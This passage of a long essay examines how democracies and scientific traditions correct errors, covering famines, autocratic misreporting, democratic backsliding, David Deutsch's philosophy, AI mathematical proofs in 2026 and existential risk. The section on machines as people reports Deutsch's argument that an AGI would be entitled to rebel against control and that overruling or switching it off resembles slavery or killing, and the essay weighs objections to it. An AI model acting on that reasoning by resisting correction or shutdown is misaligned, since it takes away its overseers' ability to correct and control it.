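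Scientific errors are likely to last longest where results appear slowly or depend on many other causes. Much of the research governments use is of this kind. If a theory about what reduces crime or helps children learn is wrong, the effects may take ten years to appear, and by then the ministers who relied on it have usually left office.

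## How well democracies have corrected their governments

A famine, unlike a bad theory about schools, becomes visible as a failure within months. Reporters can photograph the starving, and the remedy is usually known. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies deal with this kind of failure remarkably well. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy, and elsewhere he limited the claim to independent countries with a relatively free press.

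### Famine in China and India

In 1943, famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal, then under British rule. Amartya Sen later calculated that Bengal had only about 5 percent less food that year than the average of the previous five years, though other economists think he used unreliable harvest figures. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could afford. Famines seldom affect more than a tenth of a population, so on this account a government can prevent one fairly cheaply by paying people to dig wells or build roads so that they can buy food. But it has to learn of the hunger early and have a reason to act. Newspapers report the hunger, and elections give ministers, who wouldn't starve themselves, a reason to prevent a famine. When harvests failed in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed nearly five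 million people at their peak.

A famine in China from 1959 to 1961 killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people. Mao Zedong's government had pushed peasants into communes and told officials to expect enormous harvests, so local officials competed to report them. The state based its share of the grain on these inflated reports, and exported some of what it took. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar doubts.

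Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that during China's Great Famine, more people died in the regions that grew more food per head. They attribute this to the state's grain quotas, which took a larger share from productive regions and did not adjust when the harvest fell. Suppose planners want to leave every villager 200 kilograms of grain. They expect a good village to grow 300 kilograms per head, so they take 100, and they expect a poor village to grow 200, so they take nothing. If both harvests fall by 30 percent, the poor village keeps 140 kilograms per head and the good village keeps only 110. Lower quotas would have saved a great many people, but the officials who knew the real size of the harvest had exaggerated it.

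Sen liked to quote what Mao told party officials in 1962: "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below." Mao was thinking only of how information reaches the top, and did not propose that anyone should be able to remove him.

There are counter-examples of varying strength. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although Ireland elected members to the Parliament in London and Britain had a lively press. Sen fairly replies that Britain governed Ireland much like a colony, but this means that elections and newspapers can fail to protect some of the people they nominally cover. Sudan is a stronger counter-example, because it had an elected government from 1986 to 1989 and famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south in 1988. Militias armed by the government had driven many of them from their homes. Niger's elected president told the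 BBC in 2005 that his people looked well fed, while aid agencies were treating starving children. Even Maharashtra was not a complete success, since the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated about 130,000 extra deaths there.

It is better to give up the claim that functioning democracies never have famines. Excluding Sudan because it was not a *functioning* democracy is circular if the evidence for that is the famine itself. Democracies have still had fewer famines than dictatorships, and none on the scale of China's. India shows that wealth alone doesn't explain this.

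The most damaging comparison comes from Sen himself, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), written with the economist Jean Drèze. The book noted that 12 in every thousand Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every thousand Chinese. In a population of 781 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years ordinary poverty and disease killed as many extra people in India as the famine had killed in China. China had done much more to provide basic health care and food. Indian newspapers reported starvation but seldom reported the milder undernourishment that affected millions of children year after year. In India's 2019–21 health survey, 36 percent of children under five were still too short for their age, the usual sign of long-term undernourishment. Democracy therefore seems to help much more with sudden, visible disasters than with chronic harms such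 as undernourishment and leaded petrol.

### What autocrats don't hear

Chinese officials hid the failed harvest because their careers, and sometimes their lives, depended on reporting good news. The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls the general problem the dictator's dilemma. The more power rulers have to punish people, the less they can find out what those people think, because subjects who fear punishment hide their dissent. Subordinates hide failures for the same reason.

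Timur Kuran, an economist who studied the revolutions of 1989, showed how misleading the second kind of silence can be. In his example, ten people all dislike the regime, but each will protest only if enough others already are. The first needs nobody else. The second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never join. Only one person protests, and the regime looks secure. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and needs only one companion, she joins the first, then the third person joins them, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. Hardly anyone's opinion has changed, and no ruler could have seen the difference beforehand. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally to show that he had public support, and the crowd booed him. He fled the next day,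 and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

In a 2022 paper, Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite images of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent could be reported as 2.7 percent.

Autocrats try to work around this problem. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of Chinese social media posts and checked which the censors later removed. They reported in 2013 that the censors left up much harsh criticism of officials but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. This lets the leadership learn about a corrupt mayor without risking a protest movement. But it works mainly for local failures, which the leadership can blame on somebody else.

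People in democracies hide failures too. American commanders in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead, for much the same reason that Chinese officials inflated harvests. Reporters were free to travel with the troops, and from early on they contradicted the commanders. The war still lasted for years, so better information helps people discover a failure sooner but doesn't guarantee that the government will change course.

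### Democracy and growth

If democracies notice and fix their mistakes sooner, they ought to become richer. This is hard to test by comparing countries, because countries often become democratic just after an economic slump. The economy would probably have recovered anyway, but the recovery would look like an effect of democracy.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson dealt with this by controlling for each country's income over the previous four years, as well as for its permanent features and for worldwide ups and downs. They had data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. In their main estimate, becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 0.8 percent at first. Income is also persistent, with 96.3 percent of a gain carrying forward, so the gains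 pile up to

0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

in the long run. They got broadly similar results by matching countries that democratised with similar ones that did not, and by using waves of democracy in neighbouring countries as an outside push.

The formula also shows why people argue about the size of the effect. If 95 percent of each gain carried forward instead, the total would be 16 percent, and with 97 percent it would be 26 percent. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues corrected a known statistical bias in the method and got a larger effect. Markus Eberhardt let the effect vary between countries and got a smaller one. Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang separated the countries that gained democracy from those that lost it, and found that over the next few years losing democracy reduced income, while gaining it made little difference. Acemoglu and his colleagues were mostly interested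 in the long run, so the two results can both be right. The inflated figures that Martínez found suggest, if anything, that the true benefit is larger, because a country that becomes democratic also stops inflating its figures.

A gain of 20 percent is worth having, but over a generation it adds less than one percentage point to growth each year. China has grown much faster than most democracies since the 1980s, and a single average doesn't explain why democracies do better. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken addressed the question of bad rulers more directly in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. Growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after a democratic leader died. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under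 Mao and 6.4 percent afterwards. This fits Popper's expectation that removable rulers do less damage, though constraints such as courts and parliaments may limit the damage more than elections do.

### What voters punish

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters are poor at telling good governments from bad ones. Their most famous example is from July 1916, when sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast and holidaymakers stayed away. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the state's beach counties than Achen and Bartels would have expected. They also studied droughts and floods across the twentieth century, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Even on the economy, they found that voters mostly rewarded income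 growth in the last few months before an election and forgot the years before.

In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined Achen and Bartels's evidence on shark attacks, using data on every fatal attack in the United States since the 1870s. They found little sign that attacks cost presidents votes. The New Jersey result also depended on which counties Achen and Bartels included and how they measured the change. Achen and Bartels replied that most attacks do no economic harm, so nobody should expect them to affect votes. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves the claim resting on a handful of counties in one election, so this evidence no longer deserves much weight.

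The weather results are harder to dismiss, but they may not show irrational voting. Governments can't prevent droughts, but they can prepare for them and help afterwards, and voters can see after a disaster whether they did. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that voters did punish presidents and governors for weather damage, but responded much more strongly to how those officials handled it. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, so voters were evidently paying some attention.

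Voters give much less attention to prevention than to relief. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with votes by county between 1988 and 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparation. This gives politicians an electoral incentive to spend after a disaster rather than before it, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage.

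Some critics conclude that ignorant people should have less say. The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed giving informed people more votes, or barring those who fail a test of basic economics and political science. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023), in *The New Libertarian Elitists*, answer that people are bad at finding faults in their own reasoning but good at finding them in other people's, so a group that argues can do better than its members. Experiments support this for some problems. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9 percent of students solved a logic puzzle alone, while 75 percent of small groups solved it. But the puzzle had a right answer that people recognised once somebody explained it, and the students discussed it face to face. Most voters talk politics with people who agree with them. Farrell and colleagues accept that argument corrects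 bias only in the right circumstances, so their case is a better reply to Brennan than to Achen and Bartels. Somebody would also have to set Brennan's test, and the people it excluded could not vote to change it.

### The confidence trap

The British political theorist David Runciman thinks democracies fail to prevent crises partly because they are good at surviving them. His book *The Confidence Trap* (2013) covers seven crises, from the last year of the First World War to the financial crash of 2008. In each, democracies looked slow and divided, and many observers thought autocracies would outdo them. The democracies then changed leaders and policies until something worked, while their autocratic rivals were more likely to stick with a failing plan. Runciman took the idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, who noticed in the 1830s that Americans made many mistakes and repaired most of them.

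People in democracies know this history, and it makes them complacent. If their country has always survived its crises, no particular crisis seems urgent, and the painful steps that would prevent the next one can wait. Before 2008, the rich democracies had gone decades without a banking collapse, which persuaded bankers and regulators that they understood the risks. Governments then succeeded in stopping the crash from becoming another Great Depression, but that success might well encourage the next generation of bankers to be just as confident.

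Runciman's account fits the evidence that voters reward relief and ignore preparation, but seven crises are not much evidence that democracies are good at surviving them. A democracy with a one in ten chance of collapsing in each crisis would still have a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of surviving all seven, and if it did, its citizens would feel quite safe. The book also concentrates on large, established democracies, especially the United States, while German democracy did not survive the crisis of the early 1930s. Nor is complacency inevitable, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before most of the harm from ozone depletion had happened.

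### Whether democracies can repair themselves

The mistakes described so far did not damage the institutions that correct governments, but an elected government can also damage those institutions. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Gothenburg, tracks such damage by asking thousands of experts to rate elections, courts, media and other institutions in 179 countries. It combines their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. One index covers elections and the freedoms they need, and a second adds checks on the government by courts and parliament.

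*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more so. Governments that weaken democracy usually start by restricting criticism, and media censorship had become substantially worse in 32 of the 44 declining countries. In the United States, the score that includes courts and Congress fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, the largest annual drop in the country's history. Congress's oversight of the president weakened most. The scores for elections hardly moved, because experts reassess them only in election years.

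The size of the worldwide decline depends on whether one counts people or countries. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Most of that drop comes from India, whose 1.4 billion people all left the count when the country fell below the threshold for democracy. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote in a commentary to the 2026 report that some of its conclusions are overstated. If every country counts equally, the average electoral score fell only from 0.485 to 0.483 in 2025, and the broader score changed significantly in just four countries. Andrew Little and Anne Meng also suspect that experts have become more pessimistic, since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little decline. Their criticism matters more for slow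 global trends than for the American drop, because the events behind that drop are well documented.

In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) point out that most of the democracies founded between 1975 and 2000 have outlived the favourable conditions that produced them. They credit economic development and the difficulty of making authoritarian rule last. Levitsky has since described the American government as a type of authoritarianism, so he evidently doesn't think development makes a country safe from it.

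*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a democratic turnaround as a substantial decline in democracy followed within five years by a linked and substantial recovery. It calls the turnaround a U-turn if the country returns to roughly its old level of democracy. The paper found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022. Of all declines, 48 percent turned around, and for the last 30 years the figure was 70 percent. The 2026 report uses the 70 percent figure when it discusses the United States.

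But that figure includes dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed again. Of 68 U-turns, 36 began and ended outside democracy, according to *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025). A policy brief from V-Dem gives more relevant odds, covering only declines that began in democracies. About 20 percent of those democracies stopped declining before they broke down, about 40 percent broke down and soon recovered, and about 40 percent broke down and stayed autocratic for much longer. Successful recoveries began early, about five years after the decline did, or roughly one electoral term. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years.

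Bianchi and colleagues also argue that democratic recoveries no longer last. They looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether each kept its restored level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about 82 percent did. Since then, they count only two that did, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

The headline failure rate of nearly 90 percent is probably too high. The data end in 2022, and five of the 21 recent recoveries were completed that year, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. The same was true to some degree of any recovery completed after 2017. The test is also strict, because it counts a fall of more than 0.05 as failure, while V-Dem requires a fall of 0.1 before it records a new decline. The earlier and recent groups also differ, because the earlier one includes countries that recovered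 after wartime occupiers had left. Even on a more generous count, though, recent recoveries would look fragile. Nord and colleagues open their 2024 paper with Zambia, where voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. The new government has since restricted its own critics, and the 2026 report classes the country as an autocracy again.

One reason recoveries fail is that people who campaign against excessive powers may like having them, as Zambia's government illustrates. Another is that the old government leaves its allies in office. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but a friendly president and the judges it had put on the Constitutional Tribunal kept blocking reform. The new government could follow the rules and wait, or break them and set a precedent for its successors. This is a hard case for Popper's criterion, because Polish voters removed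 their rulers peacefully but many of the old policies stayed.

Hungary is now a test of the ten-year limit. Viktor Orbán governed for sixteen years and used a two-thirds majority to rewrite the rules in his party's favour, yet voters defeated him decisively in April 2026. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, is optimistic after the first four months. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has closed an office that Orbán's party used to intimidate independent organisations, and has set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. Carothers sees corruption, which independent journalists had kept exposing before the election, as a main reason that Orbán lost support. Magyar has a two-thirds majority without coalition partners, which spares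 him much of the obstruction that Poland's government faced but also means that the opposition in parliament can't stop him from making bad changes to the constitution.

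## Deutsch on explanation, static societies and thinking machines

David Deutsch thinks that habits of criticism, like those of the journalists who kept exposing corruption in Hungary, matter more than the details of a constitution, and that almost every society in history has lacked such habits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he tries to explain where they came from and what people can achieve while they keep them.

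### Explanations that are hard to vary

Popper described science as guessing and then looking for mistakes. Deutsch adds that a good guess is hard to change without losing its ability to explain, and he illustrates this with the Greek myth of the seasons. In the myth, Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, lets everything wither for the part of each year that her daughter Persephone must spend in the underworld. The myth is testable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia has its summer in January. But a Greek who learned about Australia could easily have repaired the story by having Demeter drive the warmth away from herself and towards the south.

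The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Nobody could change it to give Greece and Australia summer at the same time without losing the geometry that explains long summer days and a high midday sun. Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. Critics cannot refute a theory that can be adjusted to fit any result. Lysenko's supporters could always blame a poor harvest on careless farmers. But Deutsch has no way of measuring how hard a theory is to vary, and physicists still disagree about whether his own favourite, the theory that quantum mechanics describes many parallel universes, passes the test.

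### Which problems people can solve

Deutsch also argues that people can solve any problem with the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid a solution. If no knowledge could ever let anyone cure a certain disease, nobody would ever cure it, whatever they tried, and that regularity would itself be a law of physics. So if no law of physics forbids a cure, somebody who knew how could achieve it. He concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge.

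This is little comfort to someone who has the disease now, because the argument puts no limit on how long the search will take. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch what could refute the argument. Deutsch answered that it is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He defends it by saying that each specific claim that a problem is insoluble turns out to be a bad explanation. He also accepts that progress could stop tomorrow. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode from a software company, he says there is no upper limit to the size of the errors people can make, and that people have destroyed their own cultures many times.

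If Deutsch is right, no subject is permanently beyond human understanding, and people could in principle learn to check any machine's output. In practice, they might need years to check a decision that a machine made in a second.

### Why progress was so rare

If people have always been able to solve problems, why did they solve so few for so long? Deutsch's answer relies on memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that people copy from one another. A rational meme lasts because it survives criticism. A better way of knotting a fishing net, for example, spreads because people try it and catch more fish. An anti-rational meme lasts by disabling its holders' ability to criticise it. A society might teach children that knotting a net differently will anger the ancestors, and frighten them so much that they never question it. People keep improving rational memes, so a tradition can survive by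 changing. Deutsch's example in Nautilus is democracy, which people improved by extending the vote.

In what Deutsch calls a static society, anti-rational memes dominate and life changes too slowly for anyone to notice. In the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that people lived like this for hundreds of thousands of years because creativity evolved for copying, not inventing. A child learning to light a fire can't just repeat an adult's movements, because which movements matter depends on what the adult is trying to do. The child has to guess the purpose and correct the guess. A mind that can do this could also invent a better way to make a fire, so Deutsch infers that societies must have trained children not to. He describes the training as "relentless, finely tuned oppression" that left adults unable to imagine anything new.

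The stasis is well documented. Toolmakers produced much the same stone hand axes for about a million years. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that average income rose by only about half between the years 1000 and 1820, and it has risen more than tenfold since. The evidence for Deutsch's explanation is much weaker. Early toolmakers may have been less intelligent, although Deutsch thinks nobody could have learned to make fire without understanding it. Small groups also lose skills when their few experts die. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, where about 4,000 people cut off by rising seas gave up bone tools and fishing. Some archaeologists dispute this. Deutsch grants that population matters but denies that it was ever the biggest factor, since tiny Athens achieved more than far larger places. But Athens traded ideas with the whole Mediterranean, so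 the relevant population is larger than the city's own.

The few direct observations don't fit his account well either. Melvin Konner and other anthropologists who lived with the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, found that adults indulged small children and seldom punished them. Modern hunter-gatherers may be a poor guide to prehistory, but nobody has better evidence of how prehistoric parents behaved.

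Deutsch regards Athens and Renaissance Florence as brief enlightenments that failed. Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BCE, and in the 1490s the friar Savonarola had Florentines burn books and paintings. According to Deutsch, every creative society before the modern Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its ability to solve problems. He calls the open society "the only stable kind" because a static one will sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve. That may be true, but the Enlightenment has lasted about three centuries, and by his account static societies were the norm for thousands of centuries before it.

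Deutsch's history also gives little support to the idea that humans are inherently good at correcting themselves, since he says they mostly used the same brains to stop each other from thinking.

### Europe's rival states

Deutsch credits the Enlightenment to a tradition of criticism but says little about why it took hold in Europe when it did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives a fuller answer in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He agrees that ideas came first, especially Francis Bacon's idea that studying nature could make life better. But he thinks these ideas survived because Europe had many rival states, and no ruler could suppress an idea beyond his borders. In 1633 the Inquisition convicted Galileo and banned his books. Five years later a printer in Leiden, in the Protestant Netherlands, published Galileo's most important work on physics.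 Thomas Hobbes fled England for Paris, and John Locke fled to Amsterdam. Princes also competed to employ famous scholars.

Division alone might have left each country with a few isolated thinkers. Mokyr argues that scholars avoided this through a correspondence network that they called the Republic of Letters. Its members wrote to one another across borders and religions, so a scholar in a small German town could reach readers all over Europe. Members won fame by publishing discoveries that others could check, and fame attracted patrons. China had excellent scholars too, but a single government ran the examinations that decided their careers, and it rewarded mastery of the classics.

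Most of these European states were not open societies. Louis XIV drove out perhaps 200,000 French Protestants after 1685, and many of them took their skills to his enemies. Most of Europe's rulers would have liked to stop the correction of errors, but it could continue in Europe as a whole because no one controlled all of it. Deutsch's theory misses this because it concentrates on the culture inside each society. Europe's division also led to terrible wars between its states. India was also divided for long periods without the same result, and Mokyr replies that division helps only when scholars share a network. This is plausible, but nobody can test it because Europe is a single case.

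### Coal, colonies and earlier booms

Other historians think both men give ideas too much credit. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that people in the richest part of China, around the lower Yangtze, lived about as well as people in England until the late eighteenth century. In his account, England then pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and colonies that supplied what its own land could not. He calculated that by 1830 Britain would have needed over 23 million extra acres of pasture, more than all its existing farmland, to replace its American cotton with wool.

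Robert Allen stresses prices in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labour were worth inventing only in Britain. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. It used about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, so hardly anyone could afford to run it except at a coal mine.

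But Newcomen's engine also depended on the idea that the atmosphere has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum. Evangelista Torricelli had shown this in Florence in the 1640s, and Otto von Guericke demonstrated it in Germany. Denis Papin, a French Protestant who worked in Paris, London and Marburg, built a small model with a piston in 1690. The idea developed across borders, through the Republic of Letters. China had plenty of coal as well, though much of it lay far from the Yangtze. Cheap coal seems to explain why the engine was first profitable in Britain, but not how anyone came to think of it.

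Empire is a weaker explanation than coal. Spain and Portugal had large empires much earlier but did not industrialise. In 2022 Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that wealth from slavery had raised Britain's national income by about 3.5 percent by the 1830s. That is far too little to account for the industrial revolution, although some districts gained much more.

The historian Jack Goldstone disputes the view that the past was static. He describes many "efflorescences", periods of a century or more in which a society grew richer and more inventive. Song China, for example, had printed books, paper money and the magnetic compass by about 1100. Deutsch can call these failed enlightenments too, but the Song dynasty lost its territory to invaders from the north, finally to the Mongols. If any society that falls counts as having failed to solve its problems, the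 theory fits every possible history, and Deutsch would call that a bad explanation.

Mokyr gives a better explanation of why the earlier booms faded. People had found techniques that worked but didn't know why they worked, so they soon ran out of improvements. Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed jars in the early 1800s, but canners could improve the method only by trial and error until Louis Pasteur and others showed that microbes cause decay. Once people understood why their techniques worked, each improvement led to others. This supports Deutsch's view of explanation, even if static societies were less common and less oppressive than he thinks.

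### Machines as people

Deutsch applies the same theory to AI. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that can think, meaning that it can create explanations. He believes that conjecture and criticism are the only way to create them, so an AGI would learn as humans do and would be a person. It would not be a higher kind of being, because any universal computer can run the same programs as any other, given enough time and memory. Humans could use the same technology to think faster. Patel reasonably doubted that a human brain would be easy to expand. Deutsch shows that humans could keep up but not how soon, and they might spend decades alongside AGIs that think a thousand times faster.

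Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess program. Programmers improved chess programs by increasingly confining them to moves that lead towards a win. An AGI might refuse to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a different game. Nobody can specify in advance what it should produce, just as parents can't for a child. Deutsch compares an AGI built with a compulsion to play chess to a child brought up without the ability to decide how to live. He thinks it would be wrong to make either, and that such a being "would be morally entitled to rebel". He told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024) that an AGI which doesn't own the computer it runs on is a slave.

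This is an argument against human control itself. If an AGI is a person, switching it off could amount to killing it, and a permanent right to overrule it is slavery. Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals and wants courts to punish them, for example with fines, under the same laws as everyone else. People who use his account of error correction to argue for keeping humans in charge of AGIs have to reject his conclusion about them.

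They may have grounds to reject it. Deutsch bases personhood on creativity, and a machine might create explanations without feeling anything. He told Sana that nobody can be sure how consciousness and creativity are related without a theory of AGI, though he would be very surprised if they were independent. He also sees no reason why an AGI that grew up among decent people would become an enemy of civilization. But children are born with a need for affection and approval that helps parents raise them, and a machine might have no such need. Deutsch also concedes that if people tried to evolve AGIs in a virtual world, nobody would know how to prevent a static culture from developing there.

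Voting is another difficulty, because if each copy of an AGI has a vote, anyone with enough computers can manufacture a majority, and Popper's criterion fails. When Naval asked about a billion copies, Deutsch answered that copies need expensive hardware and that society could adjust its institutions with a bit of goodwill. He pointed out that children and recent immigrants have human rights but no vote. If AGIs also lacked the vote, even for a while, humans would keep the final say over who governs, which is much of what supporters of human control want.

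Deutsch's theory supports human control only of machines that cannot create explanations. Giving Siri humiliating tasks does it no harm, he writes, so humans may control such systems as they like. Humans would also have a strong reason to control them, because a society that left its decisions to machines incapable of new ideas would become static, however efficiently the machines ran it.

Deutsch has answered that existing ones cannot. He likes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and thinks they let him write about twice as fast, but he calls them almost the opposite of the way to AGI. He told Patel that only an AGI could have had the idea that people would want a smartphone. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay that draws on Deutsch, makes the stronger claim that language models only remix their training data.

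### The proofs of autumn 2026

Deutsch gave these interviews before AI systems began solving famous problems in mathematics. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, as Quanta Magazine reported. A proof about the equations of fluid flow followed in September. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009.

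The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock face with a set number of hours. If all the equations can be true together, they are easy to solve, because choosing one number determines the numbers connected to it. The conjecture states that if only 99 percent can be true together, then on a large enough clock, finding numbers that satisfy even 1 percent is NP-hard. This means that no fast method exists unless thousands of other hard problems also have fast solutions. Researchers try to prove results like this with a code, which writes out a solution with so much repetition that a checker who reads only a few symbols will probably notice an error. Attempts with two well-known codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, had stopped making progress.

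The AI's proof used a different code. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes texts that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent him that night. She described "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "some alien craziness", and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She then spent weeks on it with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she was summing up the new idea as "Hadamard with a noise test" by the end of October, and in November she gave a three-hour public lecture on how it gets around the earlier obstacles.

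The Hadamard code and noise tests in her later description both existed already, so a sceptic might call the result remixing. Deutsch rejects that kind of argument. When Naval raised the idea that creativity is just mixing things together, Deutsch replied that only the word "just" is false. Skyscrapers combine older ideas, yet nobody could have built one when people were banging rocks together. By the same reasoning, a code that solves a problem no earlier code could solve is new knowledge, even if all its parts are old.

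Other sceptics treat mathematics as a special case. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can deduce theorems from given premises but cannot come up with new premises, as Einstein did with gravity. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, accepts that computers make discoveries in closed spaces with fixed rules, but not in sciences where people must first agree on what counts as data. Both could be right about physics. Deutsch can't easily use their argument, because he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge as they create any other kind, by conjecture. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically, but somebody first has to guess which intermediate results to prove.

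He has two better replies. One is that new knowledge does not always come from a thinker. Evolution produced the first wings without understanding anything, and an AI system might do something similar at great speed. But evolution can't leap over gaps, because every intermediate animal has to survive, and Deutsch regards such leaps as the distinguishing feature of explanatory thought. Using ideas from a distant field to settle a question of Erdős's looks more like a leap than a small step.

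Deutsch would also reply that a proof is not always an explanation. He told Sana that he can follow a famous quantum search algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight and that AI proofs have not done so.

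That is too sweeping. Moshkovitz found enough insight in one of the AI proofs to fill three hours. Another proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, and Aaronson reports that four researchers wrote what looks like a beautiful exposition of that proof. People could find explanations in these proofs, though nobody knows whether the AI systems had those explanations in any sense that Deutsch would accept.

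Deutsch also has a stricter test, whether a machine chooses its own problems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who denied that AI is creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes the same complaint about people who always find a new reason not to be impressed. The charge is less fair to Deutsch, who had written in 2019 that thinkers choose their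 own objectives.

People chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so those results do not meet Deutsch's test. But the test is too strict for deciding whether something can create explanations. Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and nobody thinks Moshkovitz was less creative for working on someone else's problem. After October, it is hard to maintain that existing systems only remix what they have read, so it is riskier to defend human control by arguing that machines can't have new ideas. It is much less clear how well they would correct mistakes outside mathematics. Lean can check 17 million lines mechanically, but there is no such program for checking a tax policy or a claim about somebody's rights.

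## Irreversible mistakes and the value of keeping options open

A parliament can repeal a bad tax, and a court can sometimes restore lost rights, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot protect people from dangers of this size. Anyone who values human control because humans correct their mistakes needs to answer his argument.

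### Trial and error needs survivors

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. He classes the thinning of the ozone layer as a global risk that people can endure. He puts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years in the same class because humanity could eventually recover from it, however horrible it was. An existential risk could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee these dangers and pay to prevent them before one had ever happened.

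That rules out learning from disaster, but people can still criticise a plan before they act on it. Popper said that scientists let their theories die in their place. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists raised the concern that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't find out by trial and error, so they checked the physics and concluded that it wouldn't.

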